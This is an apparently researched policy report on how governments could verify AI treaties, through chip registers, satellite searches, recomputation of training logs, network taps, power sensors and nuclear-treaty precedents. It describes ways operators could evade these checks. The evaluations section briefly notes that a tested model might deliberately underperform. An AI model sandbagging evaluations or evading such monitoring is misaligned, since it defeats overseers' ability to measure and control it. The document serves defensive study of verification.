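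Governments may not trust the chips either. In August 2025, China accused Nvidia of building backdoors, or hidden ways to gain access, into its chips (Schneier on Security, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). Whether or not that was true, a location check from an American company would likely invite the same accusation. One answer is for both countries to develop and test the equipment together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to do research that both sides would trust. Its team, which includes Chinese, American and British researchers, cautions that some of the available methods are more mature than others.

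Even a perfect location check shows only where a chip is, and its user may be in another country. Chinese companies can generally rent computing power in foreign data centres without breaking American export rules, and Epoch left such rentals out of its smuggling estimate. A register would correctly list the chips in a Malaysian data centre but not show that a developer in Beijing was training a model on them. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would require cloud companies to verify who their customers are, as banks do. The companies would also have to share what they found, because a customer could rent from more than one of them.

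### Searching for buildings

Satellites can look for undeclared data centres without any country's permission. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a large site needs a lot of cooling equipment, which is visible in ordinary images. Infrared images can show the heat itself. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how these signs weaken as a site shrinks, assuming each chip uses about 1 kilowatt.

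| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of this size | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Similar to that of a hospital or hotel | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Similar to that of an ordinary commercial building | 10,000 to 30,000 |

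They conclude that inspectors could find most sites with 10,000 chips or more if nobody was trying to hide them. The 10²⁶ FLOP run in the example would need well over 10,000 chips if it took a hundred days, and slightly fewer than 10,000 if it took a year. The 10²⁴ FLOP run would need far fewer in either case.

The 10-megawatt boundary is uncertain because it comes from a single test of a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one, but the test included only four smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. They also warn that inspectors could not rule out a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips if a state was actively hiding it, although the larger site would be hard to conceal.

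Researchers outside government already search for data centres in this way. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI combines satellite images with building permits and company statements. At one site, Epoch saw that gas turbines and batteries appeared to be connected, compared this with tweets from Elon Musk, and concluded that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors were running. By November 2025, its map covered about 15% of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered. Epoch was looking only for the largest sites, so the other 85% is not necessarily hidden.

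Electricity records can also help find data centres. Most businesses use much less power at night, whereas a data centre runs at nearly the same level around the clock. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories also use power steadily. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts. A steady load of 10 megawatts is a reason to look more closely, but one of 0.1 megawatts doesn't stand out among millions of commercial customers. The records also leave out electricity that a site generates for itself, and a government hiding a project could order the utilities that hold them not to cooperate.

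*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images and other public information as a supplement to stronger methods. That seems right, because a satellite image can reveal an unexplained building for inspectors to ask about, but it cannot show what is inside.

### What people can reveal

A secret data centre needs people to build it, maintain it and run programs on it. Baker and colleagues consider three ways of learning what these people know. A whistleblower programme would protect and reward employees who reported violations confidentially. Inspectors could interview staff and compare their accounts. Finally, national intelligence agencies could recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers, as they already do.

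These methods need no new technology, and states have used all of them before. They also work for unregistered chips. But nobody knows how often they would succeed, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or 92%, with 500 people, but only 22% with 50. Both figures would be lower if the government chose its most loyal staff or threatened their families. Small sites are hard to detect by any method, partly because they use less power, need less cooling and employ fewer people who might talk.

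Another drawback of intelligence is that an agency may be unable to reveal its evidence of a violation without exposing the spy who supplied it, in which case other countries have to take the agency's word. Baker and colleagues note that third parties find intelligence harder to verify than the other methods. Intelligence is most useful when an agreement lets a suspicious government ask for an inspection, because the inspectors can then find evidence that everyone can see.

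Even without a treaty, the United States could get better at finding out who has these computers. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed making chip smuggling a top priority for American intelligence and creating a programme for whistleblowers who report it. An agency that learned to follow smuggled chips would have much of the expertise needed to find a secret data centre.

### Training spread over many sites

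Most of these methods depend on large training runs taking place in large data centres. If developers can spread a run over many small sites, each site may look harmless and be too small to require registration. Scher and Thiergart expect a cheating government to do this, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s draft treaty requires countries to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. It already prohibited secretly linking smaller clusters, but MIRI found the draft inadequate because inspectors might have been unable to enforce that prohibition. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes one of its researchers' simulations of these secret networks. MIRI then changed the registration rule to count a cluster's memory as well.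 It estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces a cheater to use five times as many sites.

Such a network would have tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. MIRI, which wrote the treaty it is defending, thinks someone would almost certainly report the network, or an inspector who found one site could trace others. This is plausible for a model as large as today's best. But the simulation extends results from smaller experiments to a scale nobody has tried, and the number of sites will fall as training needs less computing power.

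The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, and that with serious effort they could be ready to check AI in data centres within a few years. The second finding is easier to accept for data centres than it would be for thousands of scattered sites. Baker and colleagues also limit their conclusions to uses of thousands of advanced chips over several months.

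### Older chips and Chinese factories

If inspectors could track every new chip, they would need only one thorough search for hidden ones, when the agreement began. After that, a secret stockpile could not grow, and its owner would struggle to replace chips that failed. This is a strong reason to start counting chips early, even before governments have agreed on what to limit, because each year without a register adds chips that inspectors will later have to find.

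New chips are easiest to track when TSMC makes them. China is building its own chip industry, where the government could control the factory, the sales records and the customer. That industry is still small. In 2025, American officials estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, the best of them comparable to the H100. CNAS reported that only two of 22 notable Chinese models had been trained on Chinese chips. But the larger run in the example needs only 29,000 chips, about a seventh of Huawei's estimated maximum for 2025, so even a small industry could supply a secret project if nobody counted the chips it made.

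Even the records from outside China have gaps. *The H20 Problem*, by the Washington think tank IFP, reports that Chinese firms had advanced chip dies made for them, in some cases in breach of American rules. A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. Huawei had also stockpiled dies and memory. Inspectors who counted only finished chips would miss these parts until someone assembled them.

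The remedy is to put inspectors in Chinese factories as well as foreign ones. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think a state could secretly build a factory for the most advanced chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. They expect this to become possible as the amount of computing needed for dangerous AI falls, but a chip factory would still be easier to find than the data centre that used its chips. The remaining problem is political, because China would have to open one of its most strategically sensitive industries to foreigners, including Americans, whose government has spent years trying to hold it back.

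### How large a secret project could be

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. It estimates how much computing power China could hide, assuming that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the agreement and that the United States is equally competent at carrying out the scenario's policies. On those assumptions, the group is 80% confident that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

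Even these small percentages amount to many chips, because the scenario's world has around 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029. In a discussion below *Additional research for Plan A*, a post from the same group, readers and team members refer to a median estimate of 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the project later. That is about 50 times what the run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs. If the estimate is right, no realistic search would prevent a determined great power from training a model of that size in secret.

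The group answers that the secret project would still fall far behind. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the scenario, puts the hidden share at about 1.5% and says it would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, the two governments would keep building more capable AI in data centres that both could inspect.

A project that takes a decade also has to stay hidden for a decade. If, for illustration, the other side had a 20% chance of finding it each year, the project would have a 64% chance of staying hidden for two years (0.8²) but only an 11% chance of staying hidden for ten (0.8¹⁰). The team expects detection to get easier over time as lie detectors and monitoring equipment improve, though lie detectors good enough to help do not yet exist, and a government could easily abuse them.

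The estimate of a decade depends on computing power continuing to matter more than ideas. The scenario is meant to keep it that way: permitted projects can add chips, but research into better methods is strictly limited because methods, unlike chips, can leak. One reader asked what would stop the secret project from discovering the forbidden methods itself. This objection is serious, especially once AI does most of the research. The team admits that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains very uncertain.

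The same number of hidden chips would matter more under a complete halt. In the scenario, a secret project has to catch up with rivals that have over a hundred times as much computing power and are still advancing. If everyone else had stopped, it would only have to pass the point where they stopped. Training methods that need less computing power would eventually help it in either case. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous model, rivals who do not trust each other will no longer be able to police an agreement by counting chips. It therefore calls for the time an agreement provides to be used within a decade or two.

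## Checking what known computers are used for

Suppose a country has declared a data centre with 100,000 AI chips and inspectors have counted them. The operator says it uses the chips to answer customers' questions and to train only small models. The inspectors have to find out whether this is true, but the operator won't let them read its code, model weights or customers' messages, because a rival government could use all three.

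Baker and colleagues write that inspectors have to confirm three things: that the operator did the work it declared, that the agreement permits this work, and that the chips did nothing else. A cheat needs to defeat only one of these checks, so the system is about as reliable as its weakest check.

### Records of the work

The operator begins by keeping a log. For a training run, it saves the code, the data, the random numbers the program used and, at regular intervals, a copy of the model's weights. Each copy is called a checkpoint, and the work between two checkpoints is called a segment. For inference (running a finished model), the operator saves the requests and the answers.

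The inspectors get a hash of each log entry instead of the log itself. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing a single letter of the file gives a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. After handing over the hashes, the operator can no longer alter the log undetected, because the altered entries would not match their hashes.

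Baker and colleagues estimate that storing requests and answers adds 0.01% or less to the cost of running a large model. Customers may object to a company storing their messages, but the company could delete them after a few days, and large customers could keep their own records. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that such registers would take less than a year to develop. However, an operator can put false entries in a log or leave work out of it.

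### Recomputing a random sample

Inspectors can test a log by repeating parts of it. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking training runs, sets out a procedure that goes roughly like this:

1. The operator hands over the hashes of all its segments.
2. Only then does a random draw choose which segments to check. An operator who knew the choice in advance could falsify the others.
3. For each chosen segment, the operator supplies the starting checkpoint, the data and the final weights, and the inspectors confirm that these match the hashes.
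4. The inspectors repeat the training from the starting checkpoint and compare their final weights with the declared ones.

The operator wants to keep the checkpoints secret, so the recomputation has to happen on computers that both sides trust. In Baker and colleagues' design, the inspectors supply and run the chips, so they know that the results are genuine. The operator controls the room around them, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave. Only a verdict such as "match" or "no match" leaves the room. That is one bit, whereas a model with a trillion weights takes up about eight trillion bits. Baker and colleagues list such a cluster among the things that still need to be built. The inspectors may also need the same type of chip as the operator, and its maker could have hidden a flaw in it. Imitating the chip in software would avoid this problem, but one expert told Baker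 and colleagues that it would cost about 10,000 times as much.

Inspectors can detect false segments in a log by checking a small random sample. If 1% of the segments are false, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. These odds hardly depend on the log's length. If the log has a million segments, the inspectors repeat only 0.03% of the work.

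Whether 1% is a strict enough standard depends on the rule. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 100,000 chips perform about 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. Suppose the operator hides a forbidden run behind false segments that take up the same amount of computing:

| Size of the hidden run | Share of the year's computing | Chance that 300 rechecks find it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.9% | Almost 100% |
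| 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1% | 95% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.08% | 21% |

The inspectors would have to recheck about 3,800 segments to have a 95% chance of finding the smallest run. That is still feasible if they can tell a false segment from an honest one.

This is harder than it sounds, because a computer doesn't always get the same answer twice. Chips round numbers as they add them, and the order of the additions can change from one run to the next. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a training run has so many additions that small differences build up.

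Inspectors therefore have to accept approximate matches. *SciCheck* divides the gap between the recomputed and declared weights by the distance the weights moved during the segment. The run fails if this ratio reaches a set tolerance for any segment. The checker sets the tolerance by repeating some of its own honest training and adding a margin to the largest error.

A strict tolerance causes false alarms. If each honest segment had a 1% chance of exceeding it, inspectors who checked 300 segments would accuse an innocent operator 95% of the time. To reduce that to 5%, the chance for each segment would have to be about one in 6,000. Loosening the tolerance reduces false alarms but lets more false segments pass. If 30% of them passed, the inspectors' chance of catching a cheat would fall from 95% to 88%. If a cheat could keep every false segment within the tolerance, checking more segments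 would not help, a limit that *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) describes for chains of AI tasks.

Baker and colleagues think operators could make inference exactly repeatable by saving the random numbers, processing requests in the same groups, and using whole-number arithmetic, which adds numbers without rounding errors. Training is harder to repeat exactly, but Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on fully repeatable equipment. In some early experiments, the natural variation was also small compared with the signs of cheating.

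An operator could also build a false log that passes recomputation checks. It might join the records of two different training runs, so that only the segment at the join is false. With a million segments, 300 random checks have a 0.03% chance of picking that one. Inspectors would need a test that takes little compute to run on every segment, such as a search for sudden jumps in the weights. Alternatively, the operator could submit "training" code that merely copies finished weights out of the data file. Requiring a standard code structure and a random order for the data would make this harder, but researchers have run few tests of such defences. Scher and Thiergart estimated that recomputation would take one to five years to develop.

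### Accounting for the rest of the time

The entries in a log can all be accurate even if the log leaves out a secret project. Inspectors therefore add up the verified work and compare it with what the chips could have done in the same period. The operator passes if the time unaccounted for is too short for a forbidden run.

The calculation is imprecise because chips run at anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of their theoretical speed. They also repeat some operations to save memory, so a run reported as 10²⁵ FLOP may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵. If inspectors assume that the declared work ran at 40% of peak speed, but the operator secretly managed 50%, the work would have taken only four-fifths of the time they expected. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, this would free the equivalent of 20,000 chips for the whole year, more than enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

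Inspectors could guard against this by assuming the best efficiency realistically achievable. But then an honest operator with inefficient software would seem to be hiding something. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such operators become more efficient, which would also lower their electricity bills.

### Limiting and recording network traffic

Inspectors could make a large training run impractical, rather than look for one, by limiting how much data groups of chips can exchange. In a typical run, these groups work on different data and repeatedly exchange adjustments to the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, one full set of adjustments is 2 terabytes. Inference on text needs to send only the words.

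Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. At one gigabit a second, sending one full set of training adjustments out of a pod would take about four and a half hours, and a training run needs many thousands of sets. Inspectors would check the cables and install cameras, without seeing any code. The method uses existing equipment, and Scher and Thiergart expected it to be ready in less than a year.

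The main weakness of slowing the connections between pods is that developers are learning to train models with much less communication. Slow connections could also hamper permitted models that handle images or video. They don't limit work inside a single pod, where 128 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months. The method suits a loose limit on training much better than a strict one.

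Inspectors could also record the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every outside connection and send the inspectors a hash of everything that passed, while the operator kept the data. The inspectors could later pick some of the hashes and require the operator to produce the matching data for recomputation. An optical splitter would give the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the operator could confirm that they received only hashes.

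A cheat might smuggle information out in the timing of messages or in the technical fields at the start of each one. The device would change the timing and fill those fields with random numbers that both sides generated together. It would not remove a message hidden in a chatbot's answers. Recomputing the answers could expose such a message, but if the recomputation is only approximate, a message could still be hidden within the permitted variation.

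The device is designed to stop the results of secret work from leaving the building, not to stop the work itself. It would therefore hinder an operator who wanted to sell a forbidden model more than one who kept the model inside to design its successor. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they expect a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

Recording the traffic between individual chips would reveal more, but a single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in a tenth of a second to ten seconds. The fastest connections are built into the same package as the chip, where a tap is very hard to add. Baker and colleagues also say that identifying which program ran, using such traffic, is an unsolved problem.

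### Security features on the chip

A chip's basic software could record which code, data and weights the chip used, and sign a certificate of this with a secret key. A feature called secure boot stops the chip from starting unless that software is an approved version. Inspectors could use the certificate to confirm, for example, that a particular model was trained on a particular dataset, without seeing either. This is potentially the most precise method, because other methods infer what the chip did from outside.

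The method works only if the chip is secure against the government that owns it, and the record so far is poor. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 flaws discovered during 2024 in technologies of this kind made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Flaws in the circuits themselves usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

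Simpler versions are already on sale, and AISI has used some in a pilot with Anthropic to test AI models confidentially. Scher and Thiergart suggest that designing AI chips secure enough for a treaty could take three to five years.

### Devices attached to the chip

A separate device avoids some of these problems, because inspectors can choose its maker and fit it to chips already in use. In the most ambitious design, a second processor sits next to the AI chip in a sealed box. This processor could check the chip's memory against the log, or block the chip's connections to other chips. The box would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that such devices would take two to five years to develop, though they thought one version might take less than two.

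A sensor that measures the chip's power use is much simpler, but in early 2026 there was little evidence that it would work against an operator trying to hide something. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) pointed out that nobody had systematically tested such methods against deliberate evasion, and that power use alone could not distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation. Two later experiments, each on a single Nvidia H200 chip, address both points.

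Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's power cables and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. A program trained on some of the recordings distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training was recognizable mainly by the unusual electrical pattern produced when the chip updated the model's weights.

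The researchers then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. They repeatedly trained the program on three of the disguises and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of the training for every disguise except one, which updates only a small set of extra weights and surrounds each update with ordinary inference. The detection rate for that disguise was much lower and less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 88%. Adding a rule that checks for a brief dip in the current raised the rate to at least 98%, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for this disguise, so a new disguise might be harder to catch. The disguises also made training between 28% and 69% slower.

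Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested an approach suggested by Scher and Thiergart that needs no examples of cheating. Inspectors first record the chip's supply current during permitted work, and a program later raises an alarm when the current looks different. The program detected all 188 periods of hidden training in a day of recordings, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

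That is an impressive result for one chip, but at the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single alarm. Inspectors could also ignore alarms that did not appear on many chips at once, since a large training run would set off thousands together.

Kimpson also found that if the inspectors forgot to record the idle chip, the alarm rang almost constantly whenever the chip was idle, so they would notice their mistake. A more serious weakness is that the alarm could stay silent if the operator secretly ran training while the inspectors were setting its threshold. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training, a minute and a half in total, to the 340 stretches used to set the threshold was enough to hide one form of training completely. Testing the alarm with ordinary training would not expose the problem, because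 the alarm still detected that more than 99% of the time.

The experiment used a small model with 168 million weights, and Kimpson did not test an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to avoid setting off the alarm. Both experiments make a much stronger case for further work on sensors than for relying on them now.

### Inspectors in the building

Inspectors could also read the code. Scher and Thiergart stress that access can replace technology, so governments that need an agreement quickly could have one by letting inspectors in. The inspectors' report could be as short as a statement that the operator has kept the rules.

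Inspectors could learn too much, since they can't forget a training method once they've seen it. To reduce this risk, Scher and Thiergart suggest using inspectors from neutral countries, or ones who live at the site and have limited contact with their governments. The operator might also show inspectors code that the chips don't run, so they would still need some of the technical checks.

A trusted AI system could take the inspectors' place. It would examine the operator's files, briefly report whether the operator broke the agreement, and then have its memory erased. IFP lists this among the promising methods, but both governments would have to trust the same AI system. That would be difficult if they are negotiating because they doubt that anyone can make AI reliable.

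### Combining six layers

Because each method has a weakness, Baker and colleagues recommend combining six layers of verification. Each layer could in principle detect violations by itself.

| Layer | Main weakness | What can make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The owner or manufacturer may defeat them | Taps and sensors that do not rely on the chip's own records |
| Network taps | They miss work that stays inside a chip or server | Certificates from the chip and recomputed samples |
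| Electrical and other sensors, with recomputed samples | They may miss a small share of hidden work | More precise records from the chip |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff may be few and loyal | Devices that work even if nobody talks |
| Interviews with staff | Staff may lie convincingly | Logs and measurements to compare with their answers |
| National intelligence | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence | Inspections that produce evidence everyone can examine |

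If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, at least one would catch it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). Layers that depend on people are likely to fail together, because a project with a small, loyal staff can evade whistleblower programmes, interviews and spies. Combining different kinds of layers gives more protection. For example, a government needs hardware experts to break a chip's security, and any of them could report it.

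Some of this protection may weaken as AI takes over more of the work. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. A future project might need only a few people to run the computers and direct AI agents.

Shih and colleagues treat oversight, technical proof and secure infrastructure as complementary. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon, but that states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They do not estimate how many years each layer would take. IFP found in August 2026 that no verification technology was mature and that, even on an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide were working on it. The short development times that Scher and Thiergart gave in 2024 are therefore best read as estimates of how long a serious effort would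 take, not as forecasts.

IFP wants the US government and industry to pay for such an effort, including a complete data centre whose work outsiders can verify. It also proposes a contest in which teams receive small AI clusters, sign mock agreements, and win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team cheated. The contest is sensible because the main doubt about nearly all these methods is how well they would work against a determined opponent.

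### Why computation is becoming a poorer measure of danger

Even perfect monitoring of computation would not be enough if dangerous AI needed little of it. The second of Scher and Thiergart's three policy goals is to verify that known chips are not carrying out a large training run. They chose this goal partly because it can be defined clearly, but they warn that the size of a run is unlikely to remain a good enough measure of danger.

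One reason is that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability. If the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year, a forbidden run takes up a third as much of the data centre as it did the year before, and inspectors need about three times as many samples. A team that rechecks 300 segments this year would need to recheck 900 next year and about 24,000 in four years to keep the same 95% chance of finding the run. Computers can handle that many, but the hidden run would also become smaller than the margin of error in the accounting, and more samples would not solve that. Baker and colleagues therefore do not expect verification to keep any particular ability out of reach indefinitely, but they think it can give governments time to understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before others acquire them.

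Reinforcement learning causes a different problem because it mixes training with inference. In pre-training, the chips adjust the weights continually, but in reinforcement learning the model first makes many attempts at a task, which is inference, and the developers then use the results to adjust the weights. From outside, this looks rather like the disguises in the sensor experiments, which also mixed the two, although the developer has no need to disguise anything. Neither experiment tested this. Reinforcement learning also defeats one of the defences against false logs, because the data cannot be put in a random order in advance if the model produces them as it learns.

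Long reasoning makes a limit on training less meaningful in another way. A developer can get better answers from a finished model by letting it work on each problem for longer. This takes more inference but no training, so a model trained under the limit could still become more capable in use.

A cruder rule, limiting how many AI chips each country could own, would avoid several of these difficulties. Inspectors would need to count chips and search for hidden ones, but would not need to know what the chips were doing. But the rule would restrict medical research and chatbots as much as dangerous training. IFP warns that without better verification, pacing AI "could become a euphemism for pausing it".

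### Verifying research

If better methods are making computation a poor measure, an agreement could try to limit research into those methods. Scher and colleagues would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. IFP would restrict only the kinds of automated AI research that pass a defined risk threshold, and would move computing power and staff to safety work or useful applications.

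Research is much harder to inspect than a data centre. A new training method may fit on one page, and a researcher can think of it without using a computer. Governments could track the hundreds or thousands of people with the necessary skills, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, and ask them what they are working on. This would be intrusive, and a government that wanted to cheat could train new researchers in secret.

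Experiments are easier to check than ideas, because researchers usually have to try a method on many chips to find out whether it works at scale. An agreement could limit the computing power used for such experiments, and inspectors could look for them in the logs, though they would still miss small experiments.

Automating research may make it easier to monitor in one respect. Human researchers do much of their thinking unobserved, but an AI agent's work runs on chips, and an operator can log its instructions, code and results. Inspectors could then recompute a sample of the work, as they would for any other inference. It would be harder to determine what the work was for. An agent that makes a program run faster may be improving a hospital's software or a forbidden training run, and sometimes the same improvement would help with both.

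### Verifying what a model can do

Scher and Thiergart's third policy goal is to verify evaluations, which are tests of a model's abilities or behaviour. Evaluations measure progress more directly than the size of a training run. For example, a treaty might require developers to show, before releasing a model, that it cannot help a beginner make a biological weapon.

Inspectors first have to know that the model they are testing is the one the developer uses. A secure chip could compute a hash of the weights and code during the test, and another could compute it again when the developer puts the model to use. If the hashes match, the models are the same. The test questions and the weights could stay encrypted outside the chip, so neither side would learn the other's secrets. Scher and Thiergart thought this would take one to four years to develop. At the time, Nvidia's version of the technology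 worked only on a single chip, and nobody knew whether it could withstand an attack by a government. Until the technology can, inspectors could watch the developer's staff carry out the tests.

Interpreting the results is harder. If a model does something dangerous in a test, the inspectors know it has that ability. If it fails, they may have asked the wrong questions, given it too little time or lacked the right tools. The developer could also have deliberately trained it to do badly, or the model might hold back of its own accord. Scher and Thiergart regard secure testing as a fairly narrow engineering problem, but effective testing as a long-term scientific one.

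Timing is also a problem, because inspectors can test a model only after someone has trained it. Evaluations can determine whether a developer may release a model or train a stronger one, but they can't prevent the first dangerous model from being created. They are most useful if developers increase their models' abilities in small steps and pause for tests after each one.

A government could pass every test while keeping a stronger model hidden. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies look for the hidden model's effects, since a very capable system in wide use would probably change a country's economy or armed forces. They add that two important uses, hacking and AI research, could be hard to detect.

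## What nuclear, chemical and biological treaties show

Several governments have broken treaties limiting nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Since there has not yet been an AI treaty to break, these cases are the best evidence of what inspectors can catch and how other countries respond to violations.

### A plan that failed over who would go first

In March 1946, an American government panel published the Acheson–Lilienthal Report on controlling atomic energy. It concluded that inspections alone could not stop countries from turning nuclear power programmes into bomb programmes, partly because both needed the same materials. The panel wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants.

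Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, took a version of this plan to the United Nations that June. He added that no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and that the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before it accepted controls. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a UN commission debated where inspectors could go and what they could measure until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. President Truman had insisted that the Soviet Union would "never" build one, according to *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024).

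The leading country wanted proof before it gave up its lead, and its rival would not open its territory while the leader stayed armed. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to be easiest to agree on before any country pulls far ahead or has abilities it wants to hide.

### Nuclear inspections in Iraq and North Korea

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members from acquiring them. Those members declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declarations with measurements, seals and cameras.

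Iraq joined the treaty and let inspectors visit its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre. Meanwhile, its scientists worked on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors missed this work because they were checking what Iraq had declared. They uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers and they had help from a defector and American intelligence.

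In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol to close this gap. Countries that accept it declare far more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can also visit undeclared places at short notice and take dust samples. More than 140 countries have accepted it, but it is voluntary, and a country planning to cheat has good reason to refuse.

Detection worked much better in North Korea. Inspections began in 1992, and within months laboratory samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the IAEA asked to see two suspicious sites, North Korea announced it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal, and in 1994 agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel and new reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The country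 expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

Other governments had more than three years between North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its first nuclear test, and still did not prevent the test. A country could break out of an AI agreement much faster, since a large training run takes only weeks or months.

### Inspectors at the missile factories

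The United States and the Soviet Union began with agreements they could check from a distance. In talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, they could not agree on the number of inspections. By 1963 the Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets would accept three. They settled for banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect without entering the other's territory. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* draws a lesson for AI from the treaty's omission of underground tests, which required intrusive checks. Both countries went on to carry out most of their nuclear tests underground.

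Two agreements of 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an interim limit on missile launchers, also relied on satellites and other intelligence to check compliance. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union denied the violation for six years, then admitted it and agreed to tear the radar down.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived outside one in Utah. The Votkinsk factory still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile that looked rather like the banned SS-20 in its canister. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25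 only one, so inspectors could tell them apart without opening the canister by measuring the pattern of neutrons coming through it.

These inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, based largely on intelligence it would not publish in full. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Mayhew and colleagues think countries should raise such suspicions early and in private, because public accusations make positions harder to change. START I, a 1991 treaty, limited each side to 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads and included a 74-page protocol on inspections. Its successor, New START, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

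### A ban with no inspectors and a ban with many

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government greatly expanded its secret programme, hiding much of it in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people.

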